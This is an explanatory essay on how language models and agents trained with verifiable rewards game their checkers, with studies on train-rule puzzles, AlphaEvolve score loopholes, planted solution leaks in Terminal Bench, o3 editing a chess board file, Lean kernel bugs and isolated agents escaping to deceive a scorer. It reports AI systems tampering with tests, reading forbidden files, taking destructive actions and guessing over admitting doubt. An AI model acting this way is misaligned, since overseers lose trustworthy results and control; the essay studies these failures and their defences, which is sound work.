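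The ceiling on reward has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that passing the average reward through a bounded function does not help, because rare enormous rewards can still raise that average with almost no penalty.

A cap on reward can also misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to distinguish a bad day from ruin. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar point, which they call somewhat speculative, that a measure without a long tail may hide a goal that has one. Although a cap limits the reward an error can earn, the error can still do serious harm. A program that passes every test but deletes a customer's records once a year gets the same reward of 1 as a program that never does.

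The cap also does not stop a policy from giving strange answers. When a task is too hard for the policy, strange answers may be the only ones that earn any reward, and the tests may not have been designed to catch them.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, document this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Many rules may be correct, so the usual checker runs the submitted rule on the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the given labels.

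Some models submitted a list instead: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. The list passes because it gets every label right, but it contains no pattern and could not classify a new train. Other answers looked like rules but named particular cars, so a train was eastbound if it had car 0_1 or car 10_1. Helff and colleagues suggest that optimisation may have favoured concealment here. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule and the models kept to that format.

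To detect both kinds, Helff and colleagues used what they call isomorphic perturbation testing. It runs the same answer on a second copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name, while colours and other attributes stay the same. A rule about red cars still works, but an answer that refers to "train0" fails because no train has that name in the copy. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

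They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Hardest tier solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in the hardest tier (of 250) | Shortcuts in all tiers (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
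| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

In the hardest tier, the ordinary checker would have credited GPT-5 nano with solving about 77% of the puzzles, but the model had found a real rule for only 3%. More than 90% of all shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. On the easiest puzzles, almost every answer that passed was a real rule, so the checker would have seemed reliable if tested only on those.

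Helff and colleagues' comparison between models does not establish their conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. They base it on the GPT-4 family and the Ministral models, which took no shortcuts, but two Olmo models trained with RLVR took none either. The training methods of OpenAI's models are also presumed, not known, and the models differ in much besides RLVR. Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B offer a closer comparison because they had the same set-up, except that Olmo 3.1 was trained with RLVR for longer. Olmo 3 took no shortcuts and Olmo 3.1 took 13.

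A controlled experiment provides better evidence. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the checker with renamed objects. In the first run, the training reward and the reward on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the reward on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The first run shows reward hacking under a fixed checker, and changing only the checker prevented it. The experiment covers one model size and one kind of puzzle.

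The case can equally be classed as a specification gap. The checker was designed to compare labels on the given trains, and its code did so correctly. The designers wanted a general rule, but an answer can match the labels without giving one. The mechanism is still extremal, because the policy moved to a kind of answer for which correct labels no longer indicate a rule. Since the code had no bug to fix, Helff and colleagues had to change what the checker tests.

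Their new test narrows the gap but doesn't close it. An answer could still list the eastbound trains without using names, by describing each one's cars in full. Such a list would still pass the test after renaming, as long as no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions. Excluding it would take another condition, such as a limit on the length of the rule.

### Scores with no ceiling

Many programmatic rewards are numerical scores rather than pass-or-fail verdicts. The fraction of tests passed cannot exceed 1, but a speed-up, a count of objects or the value of a mathematical expression may have no limit that the designers know of. A wrong answer can then score higher than a right one, whereas under a pass-or-fail reward it can at most tie.

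A reward might equal the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. Honest improvements might make a program one to three times as fast, but a program that skips the work and still passes the correctness tests might be 1,000 times as fast. In a group of 16 responses with one such program and 15 honest ones, DeepSeek's formula gives the program that skips the work an advantage of +3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps that advantage from growing with the speed-up, but it also shrinks the differences between the honest programs' advantages. A program that is three times as fast gets an advantage only 0.008 higher than one with no improvement, so the policy learns almost nothing about honest optimisation from the group.

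AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for searching over programs, keeps a population of them, has a language model rewrite the better ones, and scores the results with a fixed program. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several, but they also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up. AlphaEvolve doesn't train the language model, so these results are evidence about optimising a programmatic score, not about reinforcement learning as such.

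One of the problems asks how few triangles a large network can contain, given the share of possible links that are present. Mathematicians know the exact answer, a curve of minimum triangle density against link density. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each giving one point on or above this curve. The score was the area under straight lines joining the points, and smaller was better.

AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a valid solution. The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between those points runs below it. For example, the minimum triangle density is 0 at a link density of 1/2 and 2/9 at 2/3. Halfway between, the straight line gives 0.111, but the known formula gives a minimum of 0.119, so no network has a triangle density as low as the line's. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the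 lines between them cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

Straight lines approximate the curve reasonably well when the points are closely and evenly spaced, so this is the first form of extremal Goodhart. The team replaced the lines with a bound that holds for every network: as link density rises, the minimum triangle density never falls and never rises with a slope above 3. The new score could overstate the area but never understate it, and AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. The team recognised the mistake because they knew the optimum, but on an open problem researchers could at first mistake an impossible score for a discovery.

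In the second case, the answers moved into a range where the check no longer worked. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To find a counterexample, AlphaEvolve had to build a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distance from it. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the team, describes the first attempt in a 2025 blog post, *math discovery at scale*. The checker accepted distances as equal if they matched to a high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points so close together that the differences between their distances were too small for the checker to detect.

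Georgiev and colleagues report a score that prevents this by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the points together makes the score worse. With that score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, but none with four. The apparent success had come entirely from the tolerance. Other problems needed similar guards. In a search for cylinders that all touch one another, the team required the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube, to keep nearly parallel cylinders from scoring well through rounding errors.

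These failures were a small part of a productive project. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano says that an expert might have obtained any one result in a few months, while the team got comparable results in a day or two. But someone had to inspect the strange answers and rewrite the score, which is harder when a training run produces millions of such answers.

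### What broader and hidden tests cover

Engineers can counter programs that store the expected outputs by writing more tests and hiding them from the policy. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* notes that a checker that runs only visible tests, or accepts printed output as evidence, can reward code that does not implement the intended function. If the checker draws fresh inputs for every attempt, the policy has no fixed list to store. Renaming the trains is a test of this kind, and in the controlled experiment it removed the incentive to list labels.

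Adding tests is much less effective against rare failures than against common ones. A program that is wrong on one input in 1,000 has a 98% chance of passing twenty random tests. The checker needs about 3,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. Adding tests therefore tends to remove programs that fail often before those that fail rarely, no matter how serious the rare failures are.

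Hidden tests also depend on the assumptions of whoever wrote them. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering an $n\times n$ grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. They asked for a method that works for every $n$ but scored it only on values of $n$ that are perfect squares, such as 2025. The resulting programs were optimal for all perfect squares, but when the team ran one of them on other values of $n$, it was optimal for only some. Testing on more perfect squares, even hidden ones, would not have revealed this.

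*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics and to prove that a pattern found on a finite test set holds in general. A proof covers every input, including untested ones, but only for the property proved.

When a full proof is out of reach, a checker can still limit the score to what it can verify. Tao recommends using exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error, and scoring by the worst case. The team used this approach for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A checker that tests only a list of positions would accept a sofa that passes through a wall while moving from one to the next. The team's score counted only the parts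 of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement, and AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the optimal shape. This method needs a reliable bound on what happens between the checked positions. Geometry provides one for the sofa, but nobody has a comparable bound on how most software behaves between tested inputs.

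## Passing by changing the checker or its surroundings

A list of labels or a polygon with crowded corners is still an answer to the question, and the checker judges its content. A policy can also pass by changing something other than its answer, such as the tests or the file that records the result. This is causal Goodhart, and a checker's exposure to it depends less on the checker's rule than on how much of the surrounding system the policy can change.

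Let $C$ be 1 if a response does the task and 0 if it does not. Let $W$ stand for everything else that affects the verdict and that the policy can influence. The reward depends on both:

$$R=f(C,W)$$

Designers build $f$ so that $R=C$ as long as $W$ stays as they left it. In causal Goodhart, the policy changes $W$, and $R$ goes from 0 to 1 although $C$ is still 0. An engineer can often detect this by rerunning the submitted work on a clean machine with an untouched copy of the checker. Work that passed only because the tests were altered will then fail, but a wrong program that passed because there were too few tests will pass again.

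### From response to reward

A checker has to extract the answer from the response, run it if it is a program, compare the result with some standard and report the verdict to the training software. Something other than the answer's correctness can influence each step.

Extraction fails when the text around an answer affects the verdict. If a checker searches the whole response for the stored number, a response that mentions many numbers is more likely to pass than one that gives only one answer.

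A program's result can depend on libraries, settings and clocks, so a policy that can alter these can change the result without improving the program. A checker can also fail to measure part of the work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a benchmark task with a flawed grader. The model did an unusual amount of its work outside the function that the grader measured.

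The checker needs an expected output that the policy can neither read nor change. A policy that can change the expected output can make any output match, and even read access lets it copy the answer. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases like the second, where an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluation's designers intended. A copied solution may be correct and pass again on a clean machine, but rewarding it trains the policy to find the answer file instead of solving the problem.

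In the last step, tests usually print their results or write them to a file for another program to read. If the submitted program can write to the same place, its output may be read as the test results.

An answer matcher in single-turn training leaves little of this chain open. The policy produces text that nothing executes, and it cannot reach the machine that stores the solution. An agent that works through a command line can read and change any files its account has permission for. If those files include the tests and their results, all four links are open.

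A model can pass an unchanged rule by editing the data the rule is applied to. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and won no game normally. It edited the file that stored the board. A model that could only send its moves as text would have had no such file to edit, and a program could have rejected every illegal move.

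Under a pass-or-fail reward, a tampered pass earns no more than an honest one, but tampering also weakens this protection because it may work every time, while an honest attempt at a hard task usually fails. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a task, tampers with the tests in 2 and passes, and works honestly in the other 14 and fails. DeepSeek's formula gives the tampered attempts an advantage of +2.65 and the honest ones −0.38, so the update makes honest work on that task less likely. The same trick is likely to work on every other task that uses the same test machinery.

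### Fuzzing checkers before training

Ordinary programming mistakes can make the checking process exploitable even when the policy controls only text. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray wrote checkers for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured requests to other software) and short Python functions, then planted common bugs in each and wrote a stricter version for comparison. A fuzzer, a program that generates awkward inputs, then produced the kinds of wrong responses most likely to pass.

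Over ten runs, the buggy checkers accepted on average 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none. Ray then added the fixes one at a time to see which mattered.

| Checker | Starting defect | Wrong responses accepted as Ray added checks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Took the first number anywhere in the response | 100 of 120; 28 after requiring a marked final answer; still 28 after a check for contradictions; 0 after tightening the numerical tolerance |
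| Tool calls | Looked only for the required fields | 437 of 500; 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking the values; 0 after three further checks on format |
| Python functions | Accepted printed text as a result | 55 of 100; 26 after requiring the function to return the right value; 0 after adding hidden tests |

These rates are weak evidence of how often real checkers fail, because Ray designed the wrong responses to trigger the planted bugs. The zeros show only that the strict checkers handle the kinds of error Ray had in mind.

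The exploits were easy to find within Ray's fixed pool of response templates. Random search found one within two queries to the buggy checker in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. Ray also trained a small reinforcement learner, not a language model, to choose among the templates. It earned an average reward of 0.97 from the buggy arithmetic checker, though only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict checker, reward and correctness necessarily agreed, because Ray used that same checker to measure correctness.

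The study also replayed some of the cases on existing open-source software. Math-Verify, a library for checking mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. In all ten, the stored value appeared in the prose but was not properly marked as the final answer, so whether this is a bug depends on how strict the marking rules should be. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. Ray presents this as a trade-off because the SymPy checker could read fewer formats, though it still accepted all 40 correct responses. The drawback of strictness is clearer in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where rules rejected many correct answers. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 bad tool calls only because it could not parse any of them.

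### Planted leaks in agent tasks

For agents, the checker's surroundings matter more than its parsing. Terminal Bench is a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted the same leak in every task, a folder named "admin" that held the reference solution and the held-out tests. Software logged every access to those files, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether an agent had opened them.

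They ran five agents once on each task under each of five prompts. One prompt was the original task. Each of the other four added a general warning against unintended solutions, a warning about an information leak, an instruction not to open solution or test files, or a ban on reading the folder itself. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Warning of a leak | Solution and test files forbidden | Folder forbidden by name |
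|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew about a specific leak would remove it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, but each task was run only once, so a difference of that size could be chance. Even under the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that a rule against reading the files did not forbid running them.

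The rates are lower bounds on total cheating, because the log covers only the planted files and misses any other way of fooling the tests. But the first column may overstate deliberate rule-breaking, because the notice in the folder, as printed in the paper, explained what the files were for and did not forbid opening them. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The log also doesn't show whether access to the files changed the score.

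Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. In the runs with a general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, which suggests that many agents found the folder while looking around, before they had tried the task and failed.

Clearer rules also helped in a smaller experiment. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, but in none of five after Hoang added a file defining "your ability" as the model's own reasoning. Some of what is counted as cheating in such tests is therefore a disagreement about the rules, which better instructions can settle. However, instructions do not remove the loophole, and training that rewards using it would work against them.

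### Rates for current models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is the most recent comparison. It reports how often agents running on 20 different models cheated, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

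*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates for other models of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan ran each scenario five times, and the scenarios span 11 environments. At 125 runs per model, Astra's 0.8% would be a single run. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but they clearly cheat less than the worst models.

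Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Only the first is plainly causal Goodhart, so the tracker's overall rate is not a rate of tampering. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. This did free the space, so the failure lay in what the instruction left out.

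Cheating rates also depend heavily on the shortcut available. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. Each model cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in one, where the tests contradicted the instructions, and on at most 2% in the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most on the planted leaks and least on the contradictory tests. Similarly, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's tracker, but on peralice's unfinished benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

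A low rate in a test may not carry over to other settings. In one of peralice's scenarios, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

### Flaws in proof checkers

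Proof checkers should be the hardest fixed checkers to fool. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. But Lean's kernel, which does this checking, is still a program, and in 2026 people using AI found several ways to get past it or the software around it.

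In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check. When Lean's kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped some of their parameters before checking them. A faulty term in one of those positions could lead the kernel to accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything can be proved.

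An ordinary proof could not trigger this bug, because the part of Lean that reads normal code catches the faulty term. Kumar's proof used code that passed the definition directly to the kernel. How vulnerable a Lean-based reward is to such bugs therefore depends partly on what the training set-up lets a prover submit, just as a test suite's vulnerability to tampering depends on file permissions.

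The disproof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, through an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Additional checkers give protection only to the extent that their mistakes are independent, and only if users keep them up to date.

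Another flaw lay outside the kernel's logic. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a meaningless proof a few lines long. A low-level function for extracting parts of strings caused the error by mishandling extremely large positions. Ilunga's team at the security firm Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

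These cases show that a prover could earn reward for a false proof, but not that training has taught one to do so. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean and would be likely to hear of such a case, reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without an explicit request. But an exploit reinforced by training would not need to look like a deliberate attempt. A false proof of a routine exercise in a training set would be recorded as a pass, without the attention that a false proof of the Collatz conjecture attracts.

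Lean's practical record remains good. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code, and the three papers since retracted, because of a sign error, all came without it. The post still recommends further tests on AI-written Lean code before anyone relies on it.

### The case for patching

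Defenders of fixed checkers can answer that all of these are bugs, which engineers can fix. The fix for the missing check in Lean's kernel came an hour after the report, and it applies to every proof submitted afterwards. Retraining a learned reward model to stop overrating one kind of response doesn't guarantee that it will stop in every case, and may change its scores for many other kinds.

Lean's developers have since gone beyond fixing individual bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If that set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a contradiction, which eliminates programming mistakes in the kernel as a class. Bugs could remain in the compiler and other software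 that con-leche runs on, so the developers also translated it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Getting a false proof accepted would now probably require matching faults in two separate sets of tools.

No learned reward model has anything comparable, so the reply is right about proof checkers, but it is harder to extend to the tests that score programming agents. A proof of correctness needs an exact statement of what the program should do. Logic provides that statement for a proof kernel, but nobody has an equivalent one for a test script together with its operating system, installed packages and network connection.

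Engineers can still reduce $W$ without knowing every exploit. They can keep the tests on a separate machine, copy over only the files the task asked for, and run the tests there. This stops an agent from editing the test files by any method, but only while the isolation holds, and sometimes it fails. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their offline environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

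Patching the checker also doesn't change an agent that has already learned the exploit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Most agents copied a cheat from the record even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. These agents learned the cheat from their context, not through updates to their parameters, so the figures don't carry over to training. But they are a reason to delete an exploit from shared records and training data as well as block it.

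### A checker that changes between runs

If developers inspect the results, patch the checker and train again, the checker stays fixed within each run but changes between runs. This process resembles the periodic retraining of a reward model that Gao and colleagues considered. The main difference is that a patch is easier to inspect, because an engineer can run old responses through both versions of the checker and list every verdict that changed.

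If the average reward falls from 80% to 70% after a patch, the policy may have become worse or the checker may have become stricter. Scoring the old policy's responses with the new checker is necessary to separate these effects. The starting model also matters. If a run continues from a policy trained on the old checker, the old exploits may already be common, and any variant that the patch missed will then be easy to find.

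A developer who keeps one version of a checker such as Lean for a whole project, so that results stay comparable, also keeps that version's bugs.

Repeated patching also creates a selection effect, because developers fix only the exploits they notice. If a checker has 20 exploits and 15 leave obvious traces, patching those 15 leaves the next policy with the five that are hard to see. When visible cheating stops after several rounds, the exploits may be gone, or the developers' inspections may be missing the ones that remain. Developers can distinguish these cases by auditing a random sample of passing work with a different method, since repeating the same inspections would miss the same exploits.

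## Meeting the check exactly while missing what was wanted

Suppose the patching has succeeded, so that the checker's code has no bugs, the policy cannot change anything around the checker, and every response it accepts meets the rule its designers wrote. This closes the implementation gap but not the specification gap. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that satisfies an objective's literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. One of its examples is a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark, which can work even if the teacher marks without error.

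### Rewards that are flat where people have preferences

A proxy is flat in some dimension if responses can differ along it and still earn the same reward. In a standard example, a robot gets the highest possible reward for finishing a task whether or not it breaks a vase on the way. The work that matches types of Goodhart failure to levels of specification classifies this as extremal Goodhart, because the proxy is a simplification that leaves out something people care about. An answer matcher is flat in every dimension except the final answer.

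Flatness does not by itself push a policy towards worse responses. Let $a(y)$ measure some quality that the checker ignores, such as the soundness of the reasoning. The optimal policy under the RLVR objective reweights the starting model's responses by $e^{sR}$, where $s=1/\beta$. For a single prompt, the average quality changes as $s$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[a]=\mathrm{Cov}(a,R).$$

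If a quality the checker doesn't measure is uncorrelated with passing, training leaves its average unchanged. If responses with more of that quality pass more often, training raises the average, and if they pass less often, training lowers it. Suppose half of a model's solutions to a problem are careful and pass 40% of the time, while the other half take a shortcut and pass 60% of the time. If training leaves the model producing only the solutions that pass, 40% of them will be careful, down from 50%. With the pass rates swapped, 60% would be careful. Shared parameters make real training less predictable, but the sign of the covariance between the quality and passing is a reasonable first guess at whether the quality will rise or fall.

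### Right answers by unsound steps

Rewarding right answers should improve reasoning on the whole, because sound reasoning usually makes a right answer more likely, except on problems where the model can reach the answer some other way. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained for 200 steps on final answers alone. Four annotators read its correct answers to competition problems and sorted the unsound solutions into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. In 22 cases a bad method happened to give the right number, as in simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In 21 cases, which the team calls "miracle steps", the correct result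 simply appeared after confused or invalid working.

To find out where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. The team suspects that the model had memorised some answers during pretraining, but acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

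Unsound solutions matter most when a model gets many attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME competition, the model gave the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but a sound solution on only 26.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the solutions for soundness, and its grades agreed well with those of human experts. The leading models of 2025 also produced unsound solutions. On questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly by unsound reasoning, the team found faults in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. Those questions invite unsound reasoning more than most, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

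*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, proposes an explanation but does not test it. The explanation is that a reward for final answers makes guessing a candidate and checking it better than giving up, and that the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by search.

None of this establishes that training on answers makes reasoning worse. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that tests requiring a valid chain of reasoning as well as a right answer often show larger gains from RLVR than tests of the answer alone. A positive covariance would produce this pattern. The unsound solutions that Mang and colleagues found would then be ones the reward fails to remove, concentrated on problems where the model has a shortcut.

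Reasoning can also stop mattering to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut the model's reasoning short at each point and recorded how much its probability of giving the same answer changed. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the original question, and counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts agreed.

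In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks. The effect of the reasoning on the answer fell in 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell in 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. The reasoning there was mostly unnecessary, and rewarding only the answer did not encourage the model to keep it informative. This is harmless for someone who only wants answers, but it is a loss for a developer who hopes to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

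### A task where a program can score the reasons

Most studies of reasoning need a person or a language model to judge whether the steps are sound. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute both the answer and the reasons exactly. A software policy allows or blocks an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The model has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible for it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can list every smallest set of features that settles a given decision.

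The exact reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of necessary features that the model cites). If three features settle a decision, the model gets a score of 1 for citing only those three and 0.55 for citing them along with five irrelevant ones.

Before training, the team measured how often each of several simpler checkers would prefer the worse of two explanations. A checker that looked only at the decision did so 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each checker for 150 steps and scored the results with the exact reward, on which the model started at 0.731.

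| What the training reward measured | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Precision and recall, computed exactly | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| The same, with a language model identifying the cited features | 0.865 |
| The decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features suffice to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |

With the decision-only checker, every response soon gave the right decision and earned the full reward. In 137 of the 150 steps all the advantages were zero, and the explanations stayed about as good as before. The only failure here was flatness, which meant missing the improvement of about 0.14 that the exact reward would have brought.

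The last two rewards in the table did evaluate the reasons, but only in part. Neither penalised irrelevant features, so the policy learned to add them, and some explanations cited eight features where three were enough. In these runs, training with a fixed program that measured only part of what makes a good explanation produced a worse model than training with one that ignored explanations. A partial measure creates an incentive where there was none, and that incentive may push the policy in the wrong direction.

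It is uncertain how much rewarding sufficiency lowers the exact score. When the team repeated the experiment with different software and models, the score fell by 0.017 to 0.096 relative to the control, instead of about 0.2. In one of those repeats, the decision-only checker did as much damage. In a single run of 150 steps, the language-model judge in the table did no harm, which suggests that a learned component is not always the weak part of a reward.

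### Why guessing beats admitting doubt

Honesty about uncertainty is the clearest example of a quality that a reward erodes by neglecting it. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a wrong answer and "I don't know" get the same reward. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under any grading of this kind, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

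Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness directly encourages a model to guess rather than admit that it doesn't know. If a model says that it doesn't know in 15 of 16 responses and guesses correctly in the other, DeepSeek's formula gives the lucky guess an advantage of +3.87 and each honest response −0.26. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward also does nothing to make a model state its errors less confidently.

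Tu and colleagues compared how often models declined to answer factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left 81. On the questions both attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and its confidence matched its accuracy better, but it was only modestly accurate on the extra questions it attempted. Training a model to imitate one that seldom abstains reduces abstentions about as much as reinforcement learning does. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered before it learned to reason, while a version fine-tuned on R1's reasoning left 76 and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63.

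One remedy is to charge for mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then has the expected score

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. Answering earns 0.2 on average if the model is 80% sure and loses 0.6 if it is 60% sure. The proposal concerns tests, but a checker can apply the same rule in training, since a program can tell "I don't know" from a wrong answer.

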